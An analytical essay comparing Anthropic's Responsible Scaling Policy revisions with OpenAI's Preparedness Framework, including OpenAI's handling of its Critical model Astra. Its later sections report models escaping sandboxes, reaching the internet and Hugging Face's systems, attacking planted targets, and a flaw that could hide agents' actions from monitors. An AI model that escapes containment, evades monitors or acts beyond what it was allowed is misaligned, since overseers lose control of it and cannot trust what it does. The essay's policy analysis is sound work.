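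In version 3.3, from 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team can use it in place of scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The threshold also now covers harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19, rather than only harm "far beyond" it. The first change probably makes the threshold harder to reach, and the second makes it easier. Neither change affects when Anthropic must delay, because no promise to delay depends on this threshold.

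The July amendment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is important because it revises the automated R&D threshold, on which both promises depend. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, extra computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in one year. At double the speed, a year would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

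Anthropic decided that it does *not* count as crossing the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays flat or slows. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year, but human researchers are running out of easy ideas and would now achieve only a threefold gain. If AI tools bring the gain back to ninefold, they have doubled the speed of progress, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just stay steady. That is reasonable as a definition, but it means AI could do a large share of the research without triggering either promise to delay.

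By this measure, Anthropic was probably still below the threshold that summer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company found AI made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Even doubling the speed of work would not be enough by itself, because under the policy, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

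Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic wants to protect its most sensitive information as the company grows, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports in use

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of hard requirements. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic may change these goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

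Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the outcome of one goal. In February the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The Roadmap can therefore lead to real work on time, at least when the goal is a research project that the company wants anyway. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, and missing the deadline would not have stopped any release.

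Risk Reports are more substantial. In each, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The reports cover released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic published the first report in February, and it includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier AI company. If those benefits count in favour of proceeding, a company that believes in its mission will find it hard to conclude that it should stop.

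In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also took a worse view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Part of a required safeguard was missing, though nobody had decided to proceed without it. No exception clause can deal with a gap that nobody knows about, but a duty to review past practice can reveal it, even if late. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

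### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic says the old policy had some successes: it pushed the company to build better classifiers, ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The announcement also gives three reasons for the change.

First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US federal politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5,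 the security level meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do leading safety research. Anthropic says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year and felt that some old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He denies that a high risk from current models or a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the change.

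These reasons support some of the changes better than others. If a safeguard is impossible, promising to halt until it exists means promising to halt indefinitely, and a company facing competition probably won't keep that promise. That doesn't justify dropping the promise for safeguards that are feasible but late. Competition is still some reason to drop it, since a delay of a few months could eliminate a developer's lead. But Anthropic could have kept a short, fixed pause for feasible safeguards, with an exception for impossible ones, instead of removing the general rule.

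Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They see three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for when rivals are careless, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would tempt the company to claim that its contribution to the risk was small. They also value the information about internal models, and doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old promise.

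Their case against the second option also applies to the new policy, because Anthropic can still cite the risk that others create to justify proceeding. Approval by the board and the trust offers some protection. But executives have a reason to avoid calling the industry-wide risk "high", because the extra disclosure duties apply only if they use that label.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic admits a high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own without giving up much, such as minimum spending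 on its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability.

Anthropic has broadly kept its existing protections, but the rewrite removed one duty that was close to applying. Version 2.2 required a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 has no such threshold. The practical loss seems small so far, since Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a long chapter on the subject.

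### One gap under two versions

Suppose a new model crosses a threshold, and the security that should go with it needs three more months.

If a model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold under version 2.2 before Anthropic met the ASL-3 Security Standard, section 6.2 would have left the company with few options beyond the isolated network. Anthropic would probably also have had to stop training equal or stronger models. It would probably have had to wait three months for a broad release, unless it amended the policy or invoked footnote 17.

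Anthropic has had ASL-3 security since 2025, so under version 3.4 the late safeguard would more likely be SL4-level security for a model that has crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Williams and Freund equate this level with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic had presented as its own commitment but now only recommends to the industry. Anthropic's own plan is for protections of ASL-3 strength, so it could release the model on the first day and start training its successor. If the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic would publish an analysis of its risks at release. The company should state in its next Risk Report whether it met the recommended standard, but the three months might be over by then.

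Now suppose the model has crossed the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has a clear lead. With the weights under-protected, Anthropic would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk is contained, so it must delay. In week six, halfway through the wait, a competitor announces an equally capable model. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so the first promise lapses. The second promise then applies if the competitor can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic keeps waiting. If the competitor is careless, Anthropic may proceed, and both models would then be poorly protected against theft.

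### Pauses at Anthropic's own discretion

Anthropic held back several times in 2026, though Appendix A almost certainly didn't require it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply to critics, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but held back their general release until June, by which time its safeguards against cyberattacks were stronger. Until then it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

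On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a partial pause that covered external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training environments. The policy almost certainly did not require this pause. Its promises to delay didn't apply, because cyberattacks aren't among its four thresholds and Anthropic did not believe in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research. The pause falls under the freedom described in version 3.1.

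The largest step came on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic had raised its safety and security requirements for starting training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. He considered a six-week delay substantial because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

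This resembles the old halt commitment in substance, since Anthropic delayed training until it had better protection for its model weights. The six-week delay is also decent evidence that the company will accept costly delays that no rule requires, although it is half as long as the delay in the example above. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation it proposes, but still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can shorten or end any of them without amending its policy.

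## OpenAI's written conditions for lowering or halting

OpenAI has its own versions of the general halt commitment and the marginal-risk clause that Anthropic dropped in 2026. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop developing its most dangerous models until it has worked out how to protect them, and sets conditions for lowering its safeguards after a rival's careless release. A separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's duties under Californian and European law, but the company still uses the *Preparedness Framework* to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

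### High and Critical capability

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It considers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and a Critical model could open an unprecedented one.

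In biology, the High threshold is much like Anthropic's CBRN-3. A model is Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon or run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and exploit them without human guidance. For self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant. It meets one test for Critical if it achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

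A High model needs the following protections:

| Category | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before outside release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For outside release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For misuse, OpenAI says it might show this by demonstrating, for example, that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misuse before it does unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy customers have access. One of these may be enough if it covers every plausible route to the harm.

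This makes an interim-measures clause unnecessary. If a filter is six weeks late, OpenAI can sell the model only to vetted laboratories in the meantime and argue that it has met the requirement by other means. Because OpenAI needs no exception to do this, the substitute has no time limit and requires no special approval. The weakness is the standard itself, which is "sufficiently minimizing" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that this phrase would be the right description for any level of capability, so it hardly defines a High standard. OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework contains no pass marks.

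### Lowering safeguards after a rival's release

Section 4.3, the marginal-risk clause, applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The company could then lower the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a biology model without comparable safeguards wouldn't justify weaker cyber protections. OpenAI must first meet four conditions, and the framework doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy any of them.

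*OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done.* It would have to show that the rival's model has crossed the threshold and has weaker protections. OpenAI tests its own models in versions that rarely refuse. If the rival's weights are public, OpenAI could train away the model's refusals and test it the same way. Otherwise, it would have no such version and might have to rely on the rival's published results. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn that these may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

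Protections are even harder to judge from outside. Attackers hired by OpenAI could measure how easily the rival's filter breaks, but not how fast the rival bans suspicious accounts or what it removed from the training data. Confirming these properly would probably require an independent tester with access to both companies' systems. Developers have sometimes evaluated each other's models, though a careless developer seems the least likely to agree to this. Errors also tend to favour a company that wants to relax its own safeguards, because overrating the rival's model or underrating the rival's safeguards makes the clause easier to use.

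*The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".* For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this would require that bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. OpenAI could test the third by giving two groups a harmless task that resembles weapons work, letting one group use only the rival's model and the other use both. If the second group did no better, that would be decent evidence that the third condition holds.

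The argument fails almost completely when the danger is the model itself. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, assuming the risks are independent. The rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model safer. The clause is most reasonable when anyone can download an equally capable model with no filter, because a strict filter on OpenAI's model would then mostly inconvenience honest biologists. OpenAI could have limited the clause to misuse, but it applies to all three categories.

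*OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment.* A dated statement would satisfy this. A useful statement would also name the rival and say which safeguards OpenAI is lowering and by how much, but the clause doesn't require these details or set a deadline.

*OpenAI must stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate this.* The best evidence would be a test that gives the same attackers equal time on both systems. Suppose they get dangerous help in 2% of attempts on OpenAI's model and 40% on the rival's. OpenAI could let its own figure rise to 39% and still be more protective, so the second condition would have to prevent a weakening that large. The comparison is harder if OpenAI has the better filter and the rival has better security. OpenAI doesn't specify who would receive the information.

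Still, this condition improves on Anthropic's footnote 17, which set no minimum. Two companies with OpenAI's clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. The duty also continues after the change, so OpenAI would have to improve its safeguards if the rival improved its own.

### How small increases add up

The Frontier Model Forum warned about "risk creep." For example, suppose the chance of a severe biological attack is 1% a year after one careless release. If five other developers then lower their safeguards in turn, each adding 0.2 percentage points, the risk doubles to 2%.

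Each step also looks smaller as the total grows. The first of the five raises the risk by a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%. The last raises it by only a ninth, from 1.8% to 2%, because the other four have already raised the baseline. Williams and colleagues note that the risk could build up this way even if every company assessed its own contribution perfectly.

A fixed baseline would help. If each developer had to report the total increase in risk since the first careless release, the fifth developer would have to justify a doubling. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline for capability, comparing a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, but it has none for the marginal-risk clause.

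### A second route with no conditions

Under Section 4.2, OpenAI's advisers also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they judge whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. This includes public evidence of how other companies protect their models. None of the four conditions applies to this judgment. The advisers could conclude that a modest filter is sufficient partly because a rival has no filter, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered anything.

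Section 4.3 should probably be read as governing any reduction made because of a rival, since its conditions would otherwise be pointless, but the framework doesn't make this explicit. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so its argument for a reduction might become public, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

### Specified or in place?

If a model is Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule does not require OpenAI to have built them. For example, if OpenAI found in March that a model was Critical in cybersecurity, finished specifying the safeguards and controls in April, and needed until August to build them, development could resume in April under this rule alone.

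Section 4.4 of OpenAI's framework goes further, requiring additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, whether or not the company plans to release it. The introduction adds that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risks of developing a Critical model. Together, these rules seem to mean that OpenAI stops until it has a standard and then continues only with adequate protection, so the model waits until August. This is the better reading, because a safeguard that has only been specified doesn't reduce any risk during development. But the word "halt" appears only in the rule about specifying a standard, so a manager could argue that work may resume in April while engineers install the protections one by one.

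It's also unclear whether the halt covers other models of similar ability, or whether staff may keep using the existing model. Unlike version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework has no default action for a model that turns out to be Critical after release.

When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, it had no Critical models and no Critical standard, and the framework's appendix of example safeguards describes only the High standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but nothing follows automatically if that forecast proves wrong. The halt is therefore a useful backstop, since it gives OpenAI a reason not to delay writing the standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model, Astra, on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules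 after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

The marginal-risk clause also applies to Critical models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That summary is fair, although the clause lowers the level of safeguards and doesn't expressly lift the halt. A lower standard would, however, be quicker to specify.

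### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's senior staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. OpenAI says this prevents the group from being able to "filibuster". Stopping a committee from blocking a decision by never giving its opinion is reasonable, but the provision isn't limited to such delays, so the CEO could also approve lower safeguards without asking the group.

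The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision but doesn't have to approve it beforehand. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the CEO can weaken a requirement without a prior board vote. Anthropic's 2025 policy required such a vote.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework requires of each decision-maker and which it only requests or allows. They conclude that it guarantees no protective practice. They argue partly that the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, but this is a weak argument because it is true of any written policy. Their point that the CEO can bypass the advisers is much stronger.

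They also write that CEO Sam Altman helps to lead the committee, which makes them doubt its independence. That was out of date, because Altman left the committee in 2024, according to SecurityWeek, and OpenAI put Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, in charge.

Under the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, published by Delaware News (2025), the committee can also go further than the framework suggests and halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. This gives people outside management a veto but does not require them to use it. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

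If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask for a "fast-track", which shortens the review but doesn't waive any safeguard. The Safety Advisory Group handles a report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the CEO. For example, if staff discovered on a Friday night that a new jailbreak unlocks weapons advice in a model already on sale, the group could review the problem that night and OpenAI could block the affected questions by morning. A rival's launch date or a customer's urgent need wouldn't qualify, because neither is a growing danger.

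### The critics and OpenAI's defence

The marginal-risk clause drew criticism within a day. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn singled out that sentence in their article. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs the company's decisions.

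OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly. Its defence is the four conditions listed in the next sentence of the announcement. Tegmark doesn't address them, as his statement is about the industry's race in general. Marcus's objection is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and would do so while a competitor was selling a similar product with fewer restrictions.

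The LessWrong review is harsh about most of the framework but calls the marginal-risk section "good". The reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but thinks a promise to announce the change and share evidence is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which is a good argument for having a clause of this kind.

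Williams and colleagues make the best case against the clause. They accept that it seems reasonable for a company to scale back safeguards that no longer make the world noticeably safer. But a standard tied to competitors lets the least responsible developer set the baseline for everyone, and they find it hard to imagine a regulator accepting this from an airline whose competitor had more deaths. OpenAI's fourth condition reduces this problem, but the worst developer would still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. OpenAI could make the clause much more credible by having an independent tester confirm the first and fourth conditions before any reduction takes effect.

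### Has OpenAI used the clause?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the marginal-risk clause. Doing so would have required a public acknowledgement, and none is known. Williams and colleagues mention no use of the clause in their October 2025 analysis. The lack of an acknowledgement is better evidence of non-use here than it was for Anthropic's section 6.2, because using OpenAI's clause in secret would break one of its conditions. It is not evidence about whether OpenAI has used section 4.2, which it could do without telling anyone.

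OpenAI has instead faced a dispute over whether a safeguard was required at all. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without extra safeguards that the framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment for High cyber models in large-scale internal use, but describes part of the risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. A model without that ability therefore arguably doesn't need the safeguards.

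The LessWrong review had already called this point unclear, so OpenAI could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were never required, so OpenAI needed no exception and did not have to meet any of the four conditions.

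## OpenAI's first Critical model, Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026, to a model called Astra. It never stopped all work on Astra, and it began releasing the model about four weeks after the first warning. It held back a lot of training in the meantime, and it published enough to show roughly what stopped and what continued. But it didn't publish when it settled what a Critical model requires or who approved going ahead, so it's hard to tell whether the company kept its promise to halt.

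### From warning to release

Some of the pauses followed a security incident and were unrelated to Astra's test results. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is a late stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI gave no dates for that pause but later said it followed the Hugging Face incident and covered some of Astra's training. It may have started, or even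 finished, before the question of Critical capability came up.

That happened on the night of 6 August. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra played no part in the July attack. OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

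Work then resumed in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Still held back | Continuing or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra activities that failed the new security controls | Astra activities that met them |
| 18 August | The largest planned RL run and a "significant number" of Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and tests, including some of Astra's |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest RL run |
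| 3 September | Wide access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Release of Astra to customers |

Other research and work on products for customers carried on, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The large runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra. For Astra itself, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and stopped any work that failed the security checks. OpenAI thus applied its stricter requirements to Astra's successors too, which is the safer reading of an unclear halt rule. We can't calculate how much of Astra's own development stopped, because OpenAI counted workloads rather than computing power and didn't publish the count. It did write that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

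### What counted as a Critical safeguard

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and set out the safeguards such a model needs, both during development and before release. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. To guard against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, OpenAI also wants a "very high standard for alignment", meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended, and a second layer of monitoring that can quickly detect and contain damaging actions.

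To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests, used classifiers to screen for cyberattacks, set stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a big improvement, but 8.5% is still about one request in twelve. If an attacker made ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent and the other layers should catch some of them, so 59% isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed. Still, a lot depends on the classifiers and account limits, for which the announcement has no comparable figure. OpenAI left further detail to the system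 card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

To test for unrequested actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks and planted tempting targets to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so Astra's result may not hold outside testing.

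Both results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. A Critical standard should presumably limit how much risk can remain, and being safer than Sol doesn't show that Astra meets such a limit, particularly since Astra can do more damage when a safeguard fails. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in the framework's words, but its announcement gives no threshold for meeting that standard.

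OpenAI's rules for internal work were more definite. Before August, the company hadn't monitored all training and use of its models with tools. It now required monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 7 August for every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If a model appears to have broken out of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the default when in doubt is to stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

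### An undated standard and an unnamed approver

Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard, so it matters when OpenAI specified one. OpenAI had some of it by 7 August, when it referred to "strengthened security control requirements". On 18 August it wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security for research. The requirements on misuse and on the model's own behaviour first appear together in the announcement of 1 September.

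OpenAI may well have had a complete internal standard earlier. If it didn't, some Astra training continued for more than three weeks without one, and the largest RL run restarted four days before the company finished the standard. A dated document would show whether an earlier standard existed.

None of the three announcements identifies who approved the release. Presumably the CEO made the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, as the framework provides, but OpenAI mentioned neither that advice nor any review by the board's committee. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group was consulted or agreed with the release.

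Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July, a few weeks before its first Critical finding, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses such risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In either case, someone at the company ran tests whose result delayed an important product, and OpenAI published that result within a day, which is some evidence that the assessments worked.

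### Compliance, stopgap or exception?

Whether OpenAI complied depends mostly on when the halt rule began to apply. Some Astra training continued after 7 August, so if the rule applied from that date, OpenAI probably broke it, unless it already had a complete standard. But the framework's development rule is for a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that it couldn't rule this out. Such doubt is a trigger under Anthropic's 2025 policy but not under OpenAI's halt rule.

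On this literal reading, the halt lasted no time. The announcement in which OpenAI found that Astra was Critical also described the required safeguards, which the company by then considered adequate. This is consistent with the text, but it lets the company control when the halt rule takes effect, because a model can remain at "cannot rule out" until its safeguards are ready. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the finding on purpose. It was worried that Astra had seen an existing benchmark's problems during training, so it built another from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and it had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. But more careful testing takes longer, and the halt rule doesn't apply until the company makes its finding.

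The framework's separate requirement for safeguards during development is easier to apply, because it also covers models that OpenAI *expects* to become Critical. From 7 August, the company paused work that did not meet its stricter controls and continued the rest. This is the best evidence that OpenAI complied, but it shows compliance only if the new controls reduced the risk enough, which only OpenAI was in a position to judge.

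The August arrangement can be read as an interim measure because OpenAI ran smaller jobs under tighter controls while it held back its largest run until it had better evidence of alignment, and it was still moving other workloads to secure environments. OpenAI also expected the safeguards at launch to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", but those restrictions were stricter than the ones it plans to keep, so they weren't substitutes for a missing safeguard. The smaller runs fit that description better, since a well-secured small experiment substituted for a complete standard. However, the arrangement had no equivalence test or time limit.

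There is almost no evidence that OpenAI used an exception clause. The marginal-risk clause requires a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI didn't justify the release in any of the three announcements by pointing to a rival with weaker safeguards. If the halt rule applied in August and the standard wasn't finished, OpenAI therefore breached the rule by continuing to train.

OpenAI most likely complied with its rule on safeguards during development and was never required to halt. The framework did change the company's behavior, since OpenAI explicitly linked the 7 August restrictions to the Critical threshold. The two-week pause would probably have happened anyway because of the July incident.

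### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and decided not to resume it. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

The incident probably happened on 20 September, the date given in OpenAI's original incident report and in its statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, gives 2 September, probably a typo that dropped the zero. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began.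 A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so most of the affected work may have stopped for somewhat less than 11 days.

OpenAI paused because its safety case for the training had failed, not because of a capability threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption proved false, OpenAI lost its argument for continuing. Tying a halt to a failed assumption is useful because a company can check an assumption about its network much more easily than it can decide whether a model has crossed a broadly worded threshold.

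The monitoring produced an alert, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause a suspected serious breach if they couldn't dismiss it within 30 minutes. That rule probably covered this alert, and if so, staff took five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control still depends on someone giving the order.

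OpenAI said it would not end the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out more red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks on its own systems. These conditions are clearer than anything it published about the August pauses, but OpenAI did not say what red-teaming result would be good enough.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them), and in some cases reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Containment alone had failed under a determined attack, and the argument for resuming also relied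 on monitoring and repairs.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its products, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

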